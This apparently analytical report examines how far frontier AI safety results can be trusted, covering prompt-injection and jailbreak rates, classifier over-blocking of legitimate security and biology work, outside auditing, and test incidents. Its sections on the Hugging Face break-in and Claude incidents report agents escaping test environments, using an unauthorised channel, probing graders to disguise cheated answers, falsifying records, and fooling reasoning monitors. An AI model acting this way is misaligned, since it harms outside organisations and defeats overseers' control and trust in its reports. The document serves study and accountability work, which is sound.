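Anthropic points out that even a low failure rate against prompt injection matters, because an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

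In its September 3 card, OpenAI reported that resistance to hidden instructions had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. If the email to a thousand inboxes worked as often as OpenAI's test attacks, it would have hijacked about 38 agents before Astra and about two now. However, OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses attacks from GPT-Red in this test, so the score may partly reflect that training.

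The security company Gray Swan provides a more independent test, built from attacks that people submitted to its public competitions. At least one attack succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on a nearly identical set of attacks. The companies tested under different conditions, but the gap is large enough that Fable 5.1 is probably more resistant than Astra.

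Even a shared benchmark can change quickly. When Opus 5 came out in July, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's September card, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, which probably explains most of the increase. The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but a true failure rate of 2% could still produce it, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks.

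Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

Failures clustered strongly in Anthropic's newer coding test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1.

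| Fable 5.1 in the coding test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Without filters for hidden instructions | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| With those filters | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.05% success rate would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. The attacker broke 18, so it must have succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. The filters stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts but completely protected only 13 more scenarios. The number of scenarios broken is the more relevant measure when an attacker needs only one success. Anthropic notes that the test favours the attacker, because a real attacker would not normally know the target in advance or be able to make so many attempts unnoticed.

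All the successful attacks were against the substitute model, Opus 4.8, so a safeguard against one danger can leave users with a model that handles another less well. On Gray Swan's public benchmark, however, attacks rarely succeeded against either model, and the success rates were about equal.

### The cost of caution

Anthropic measured the 0% refusal rate for harmless requests without the classifiers, which cause many of the blocks that users complain about. When Fable 5 came out in June, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

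In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for some users. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers blocked all of those and no others, the average would be only 3%.

Many of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories:

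- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as creating ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that professionals and criminals both do, such as developing exploits.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that tends towards defence, such as finding flaws that other widely available models can already find.
- **Benign:** ordinary defensive work, such as debugging and installing patches.

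Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two categories. They also blocked a large part of the third and some of the fourth, as a "safety margin" against dangerous requests that look harmless. Anthropic made this margin wider than it had for earlier models.

To measure how often its classifiers block legitimate work, Anthropic takes a sample of real security-related traffic, has a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and counts how many would be blocked. The classifiers blocked far fewer of these sessions for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, but more than for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need to search. Opus 5.5 also has a temporarily wider safety margin, and Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* that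 users say it blocks reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates.

Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards is another way to measure how much they reduce performance on legitimate tasks. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the hacking safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. Refusal rates miss this effect because users whose requests go to an older model still get an answer, though often a worse one.

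Fable 5 had the same problem with biology at launch, when it handed almost all biology questions to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these handovers by about 85%, but continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. That figure includes both justified and mistaken handovers, so readers also need to know how many dangerous requests the new classifier catches.

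### Vetted access

A professional security tester and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authority, which a classifier usually cannot detect from the text. Vetted access addresses this by checking the customer instead of each request.

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which gave about 200 organisations access to its strongest hacking model before Fable 5 came out. By November 2026, it had expanded its separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). As these programmes grow, more of the protection depends on checking applicants well and keeping their accounts secure, neither of which the scores above measure.

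### What "critical severity" means

Anthropic's cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 state the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The term comes from a scale Anthropic drafted after a dispute over Fable 5. Within days of the June launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut off public access entirely. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potential and narrow, but there was no agreed way to judge its severity.

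Fable 5 returned around July 1 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale (Quartz, 2026).

The draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic can use its judgement to raise the resulting level but not to lower it.

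Anthropic's statement is therefore specific enough for others to test. Anyone who found an easily available jailbreak that took little skill to use and gave expert-level help with many kinds of attack would prove that Fable 5.1 has a critical weakness. But the statement doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, including ones rated "high", or critical ones that nobody has found yet, and it covers only hacking. Before Fable 5's launch, about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many tasks), but the dispute with the government still followed within days.

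A jailbreak's rating can also fall without any change in the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate 0. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards have improved.

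Records of misuse after release provide another check on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biology. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This is consistent with the stronger safeguards working, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had caught.

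## What do outside testers add?

Almost every result so far comes from the company that sells the model. Outside testers can use questions the developer has never seen and draw the line between safe and unsafe answers differently. With a closed model, though, they need the developer's permission to see anything a paying customer can't, so the value of their results depends partly on the terms they get.

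### Who they are and who lets them in

The main government institutes that test frontier models are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test some closed models before release, by agreement with the developer. They can test open-weight models without an agreement once the weights are out, and sometimes they start earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that came out on July 16, 2026, with its weights due to follow by July 27.

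Some outside testers are nonprofits, such as SecureBio, which wrote the virology test described earlier, and METR, which has assessed Anthropic using the company's internal data. Others are specialist firms such as Irregular, which builds defences for AI systems and tests models for offensive ability. These firms are usually paid by the developer whose model they test. Rival developers fund their own tests and choose what to publish, but they sell competing products.

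*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under an individual contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what is published. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether anyone softened or omitted an awkward finding.

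The table shows what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card discloses about these terms for three groups of outsiders.

| | Irregular | SecureBio | Jailbreak testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Named | Named | Four unnamed private firms |
| What they tested | Astra, version not specified | Pre-release, helpful-only and two safeguarded versions | Astra with its safeguards |
| Special conditions | No public internet | Classifiers off for ability tests | Told which safeguard had blocked them |
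| Length of access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Irregular's results and the Critical rating

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let someone read and change any data in a widely used database system without logging in. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the products' makers.

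A second set, CyScenarioBench, consists of long attacks in which each stage depends on earlier ones. Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, and Sol solved 6. Astra's average success rate was more than double Sol's, at 59% compared with 27%. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming both models have the same price for a given amount of text.

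But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest class, Elite. This is awkward for OpenAI, because both ways of reaching its Critical level require success against hardened targets.

Irregular's finding is compatible with the browser and operating-system exploits that OpenAI's own experts saw. In those trials, Astra had web access, copies of itself as helpers and, for the browser, a total of 41 hours. Irregular's tests had no public internet access, and OpenAI does not report how long each attempt lasted. The card also does not define what Irregular counts as "fully" hardened.

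A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. The browser exploit shows that at least one set of strong defences was not enough, and Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't change that. OpenAI similarly describes all of these tests, including its partners', as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The tests still don't directly establish the "many" in OpenAI's zero-day condition. Irregular showed that Astra could break a wide range of real products, but these had weaker defences. The claim that it could break "many hardened" systems assumes that what worked twice in OpenAI's laboratory would work on a good share of Irregular's harder targets, given the same hours and helpers. That seems likely, though OpenAI cites no test of it.

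OpenAI published the outsider's milder evidence in the same card as the more alarming verdict. This is relevant to the common worry that a company will use a friendly outsider to make its model look safer.

### SecureBio's second opinion

SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8% with refused questions excluded. This was the highest score SecureBio had seen. Excluding the 7.3% of questions that the model refused in OpenAI's own run raises OpenAI's score from 55.78% to about 60% (55.78 / 92.7). The two results came from slightly different versions of the model and are within about two and a half points of each other, which is decent evidence that OpenAI ran this test properly.

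The rest of SecureBio's results add more, because they come from tests that OpenAI did not run itself.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| A further question set, called WCB | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI models | 69% | 83% |
| Evading safety screening | 0.726 | 0.728 |
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
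| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra answered questions no better than Sol, apart from its record score in virology, but it was better at long jobs with tools. In the third test, an agent reads a paper about a biological AI model and tries to rebuild the model by itself. The score is the share of the published performance that the agent recovers, averaged over six tasks. The two Astra versions in SecureBio's capability tests were also the first models SecureBio had tested that could produce workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power.

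Astra had improved little over Sol on OpenAI's own prediction tests. SecureBio tested whether the model could carry a technical project through and found a larger improvement. This doesn't mean OpenAI should have rated Astra higher, because nobody has established what score on these tasks would indicate danger. The average score on the screening test barely changed, but one of Astra's answers was the first to earn full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts had doubts about that answer's efficiency and reliability and could not say whether it would work in practice.

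Refusals offer the most useful comparison between OpenAI's tests and an outside tester's. OpenAI tested Astra without added safeguards on its own set of severe biological requests and counted 99.8% of the answers as safe. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on its own list of requests that a model should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9% of them.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an answer can be safe without being a refusal. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that answers other than refusals vary a lot in risk. Another part probably comes from disagreement over which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that Astra follows OpenAI's rules, but only SecureBio's test also checks the rules themselves, and its result makes the protection look considerably less complete.

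The outside firms that tested for jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which had to get past OpenAI's policies and leave the model capable enough to do the harmful work. But OpenAI's own team, which could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The outside firms had more access than a customer would but less than OpenAI's team, and they may have tested a version that already had those protections. Because OpenAI does not name the firms, readers cannot ask them which version they tested.

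### The version that outsiders see

The AI Security Institute tests whether a model can carry an attack through a whole network, which most developers' benchmarks leave out. One of its simulated company networks takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The institute's networks have no security team on watch, no defensive tools and no penalties for setting off alarms, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

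The institute's work on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, shows a different limit on outside testing. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The institute tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the updated safeguards work.

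Something like this can happen with any test before release, since the developer keeps changing the model while outsiders test it. More training usually makes a model more capable, so outsiders who test the abilities of an early version will tend to understate the danger. If they test its safeguards, they will tend to find holes that the developer later closes, or believes it has closed. Delaying the release until outsiders have tested the finished model would solve this, but it would take weeks, and a model can lose its lead over competitors in that time.

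SecureBio's knowledge scores for Astra come from a pre-release version, and its result for rebuilding AI models comes from the helpful-only version. Neither is quite what customers use. The scores may still be accurate, and the agreement on virology suggests that the difference was small in that case. Readers can check this only where the developer also ran the same test on the final model.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts a model or the software around it after release. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

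### GLM-5.3, a model anyone could test

Open-weight models avoid much of this, because outsiders can download the same file as everyone else. GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), was the case that drew the most attention in 2026.

On August 14, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners would have access to the model in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its protections. Z.ai had trained the model by having it practise hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which vet the users of their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them.

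According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added several safeguards, including screening risky requests, monitoring, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. It also argued that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced cyber-defence as much as customers of a few closed laboratories do.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, roughly three weeks after the weights were due. Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on September 29. Both found the model very capable. CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Anthropic's researchers found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could.

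Fasano and colleagues focused mainly on the safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, but said defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic has an interest in the findings. It sells closed models, safeguards are one of its main arguments for keeping them closed, and the report compares a competitor's product with its own. Anthropic also chose the techniques. CAISI has no product to sell, but it isn't neutral either, because it belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. Its July report on the previous model, GLM-5.2, combined CAISI's own tests with results that Z.ai had published.

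The Anthropic report is more believable than most attacks on a rival because anyone with enough computers can repeat its tests. Others have tested parts of the same claim. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's tests of the officially released model, which refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. These tests support the claim about weak safeguards, at least for people who use the model unmodified.

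They provide weaker support for the comparison with Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can evidently do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but the index suggests it does so less well.

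The bypass rate also has limited importance because skilled attackers can train the refusals out of an open-weight model anyway. Anthropic's figure mainly shows how easily someone without that skill can get past the refusals. The gap between open and closed models probably matters more to a government deciding what to worry about. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that holds, a developer that keeps a closed model's dangerous ability behind safeguards delays wider access to that ability by about half a year.

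Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 reached its answers. In one set of tests, the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Code it reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, since a model that remembers the original can spot what has changed. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and got the right answers. A grader checking only those answers would have credited the model with skill and missed that it was breaking the rules.

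### Audit cards and levels of assurance

One modest proposal is the audit card, a short record of an auditor's access and independence that accompanies the results. It would fill in the last two rows of the table on Astra's testers. It takes very little work to produce, and a developer that refused to provide one would have to explain why. It can't improve a bad test, though. If a card showed that an auditor had two days and depended on the developer for most of its income, readers would know more about the result but still couldn't rely on it.

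Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go much further, using private information to check a company's claims about safety and security and examining the whole company instead of one model at a time. In Astra's case, that could mean checking whether OpenAI really encrypts its copies of the model and whether the staff who receive alerts can stop a job. Irregular's and SecureBio's tests covered neither.

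The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how little the auditor has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system.
- **Level 2** brings more private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company.
- **Levels 3 and 4** take still less for granted. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company on anything that matters.

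Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think nobody can yet carry out the top two levels, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research to change that. So even their near-term goal would not rule out a company deceiving its auditors.

One objection to audits is their cost. Few people can judge a frontier model, and the paper lists growing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems. If demand for auditors exceeded supply, audits could become a formality. California legislators have already balked at requiring independent audits, which they dropped from the draft of SB 53. Reserving the second level for the leading companies would limit the burden, but those companies release models most often, and each major release could require a new review.

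Developers also have good reason for secrecy, because every outsider who sees a model's internals or a list of its weaknesses could leak them. The proposed remedies come from other industries. For example, only part of the audit team might see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version. This would protect the secrets, but readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement instead of the developer's, often without seeing the evidence behind it.

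That makes capture, the tendency of auditors to side with the companies they audit, the most serious of the three. A firm that depends on fees from a few AI companies can't afford to lose a client, and a company that dislikes a finding can hire a more lenient auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts to stop companies shopping around, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want other ways of paying auditors, and an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

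The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if auditing spread. The same disclosure rules ought to apply to them, though their employers' interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The accounting model also gives the argument only mixed support. Congress created that oversight body in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. A leading audit firm had approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company.

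## What happens when a safety test itself causes harm?

Developers run hacking tests with a model's safeguards off, so the test environment is the main protection for people outside it. In July 2026, during an internal run of ExploitGym, the exploit benchmark described earlier, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Within three weeks, it emerged that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had also gone beyond their limits in tests run with outside partners.

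### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI monitoring. It removed the intruder, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, did not name a developer because the company did not know whose model was responsible. The disclosure suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and did not mention that the intrusion might have come from a developer's own safety test.

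Other companies' safeguards slowed the investigation. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity on its own network, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The company told Hugging Face that day. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reported.

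In a post on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models were responsible. It updated the post on July 28 to say they had also accessed four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. The next day, it named its outside reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike would check OpenAI's description of what the models did on the affected networks, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would examine the models' behaviour.

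The full technical report, published on August 26, was much less flattering than the July post. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about the hacking test, but the staff on call let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted that decision. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They fixed the weakness they knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. The leaders handling the July 5 problem did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of these early signs.

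### What the outside reviewers could examine

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

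OpenAI wrote in July that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they had broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. A developer can deal with stolen answers by hiding them better, but an agent that tries to deceive the grader can make the score unreliable. In this case the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not run the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

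METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its reluctance to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

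The most important limit was the scope, which included the agents but excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. The public account of how staff handled the warnings in May, June and July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's post led Anthropic to start checking its old hacking tests on July 23. A week later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The outside tester Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The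 two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The company was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic weakened both points. It reran the newest model from various stages of the incident, and the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now judged that reasoning to be biased, because stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on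 the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

The follow-up also disclosed a fourth incident, caused by an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, covering much more than hacking tests, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

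In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still did so frequently. The rate was about 80% for Mythos 5 and about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both of which Anthropic had already released. The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

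Between the two accounts, on August 14, Anthropic published the risk report, which raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The report cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covers the period to July 15. Anthropic began its search eight days later, so it was right to take later discoveries into account. But it published the rating before its harsher assessment of Mythos 5.

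### What the companies changed

OpenAI says in the Astra card that after the incident it introduced strict new controls on training and testing. It paused work that did not comply, and a new model must now pass an alignment test before staff can use it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires them for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff must also pause the work after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas the test on June 27 kept running.

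OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence that they would catch future incidents, because OpenAI had improved them using examples of the same behaviour. Anthropic found that some of its own new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real consequences.

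OpenAI ran Astra's ExploitGym tests in an offline environment. That alone does not guarantee isolation, because the July environment was not supposed to give models direct internet access either. The more meaningful change is that OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to give a model internet access.

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0.0%. On September 9, six days after publishing the card, the company added an explanation of how this test related to Astra's training and to the incident, and a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The launch announcement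 left out less favourable findings by outside testers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In simulations described in the card, Astra had attacked maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

The design of a test can also make harm more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Some were impossible, so agents could pass them only by cheating.

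Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers to address this problem. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, check before every test that the environment is sealed, and monitor the model as it works. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If they instead tell the model that it has no access and this turns out to be false, the model has a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise.

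### Did openness work?

| What happened | When | Account published |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | September |
| Three similar incidents with Claude models | From April | July 30 |
| OpenAI staff see agents online without permission | Late May | August 26 |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Models exceed their limits in a UK government test | From July 25 | August 4 |

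The case for openness rests on how quickly one disclosure led to another. Anthropic published its first report only two weeks after Hugging Face's notice. Without these disclosures, the organisations that Claude models had attacked might still not know. Both companies also published facts that embarrassed them, and Anthropic corrected its initial, more favourable interpretation within about six weeks.

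The less favourable reading is that the public learned of the incidents only because a victim spoke first. OpenAI had seen warning signs for about seven weeks before Hugging Face published anything, and the earliest Claude incident was six months old. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not released its logs, so nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, but not the full set.

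This second reading is slightly overstated in OpenAI's case. Activity on OpenAI's own network triggered the July 19 alert, and following it up led staff to the Hugging Face credentials, so the company would probably have warned Hugging Face anyway. It is much less certain that it would have told the public. Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's post.

The UK's AI Security Institute did better at catching a problem itself. It had given models internet access to make a test more realistic, and its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began. It contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that two of the 19 unauthorised events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, and both published accounts the next day. However, the institute has no model to sell,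 and by August other organisations had already made similar disclosures.

On balance, disclosure worked well once it began, but the developers' ordinary reporting did not prompt it. This is a particular problem for system cards because the Claude incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. For most evaluations, the company had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic could therefore publish a test score in a system card without knowing that the model had attacked a real company during the test.

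### Would the law have required a report?

Two days after OpenAI's post, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but the bill covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Tom's Hardware pointed out, an identical event would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency powers. The reporting duty uses the same definition.

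The drafters may not have foreseen such a case. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's notice. On August 6, however, Rep. Ted Lieu was still citing unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass the bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends when a model escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and an escaped model is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so a developer could rely on that phrase instead.

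Even without the exclusion, the break-in would have had to fit one of the bill's categories. It killed nobody, and there is no sign that it caused the required $100 million in damage. It might have counted as a loss of control, or as a model concealing its actions from monitoring, since METR found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. California's SB 53 has a similar gap.

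There is a good reason to exempt testing from reporting rules. Developers deliberately put models in situations where the models might deceive people or resist being shut down, and reporting every such result would overwhelm officials and could discourage hard tests. A narrower exemption would avoid both problems by covering only events that stay inside the test environment. Developers would still have to report any test in which a model reached an outsider's systems without permission.

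That change would inform the government but not necessarily the public. The bill exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom of information laws and does not require developers to notify the organisations their models have attacked.

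## How far can the published results be relied on?

A test can produce a misleading score even if it stays inside its environment and harms nobody. Developers have documented many of the reasons, often in the same report as the score.

### A low score leaves the question open

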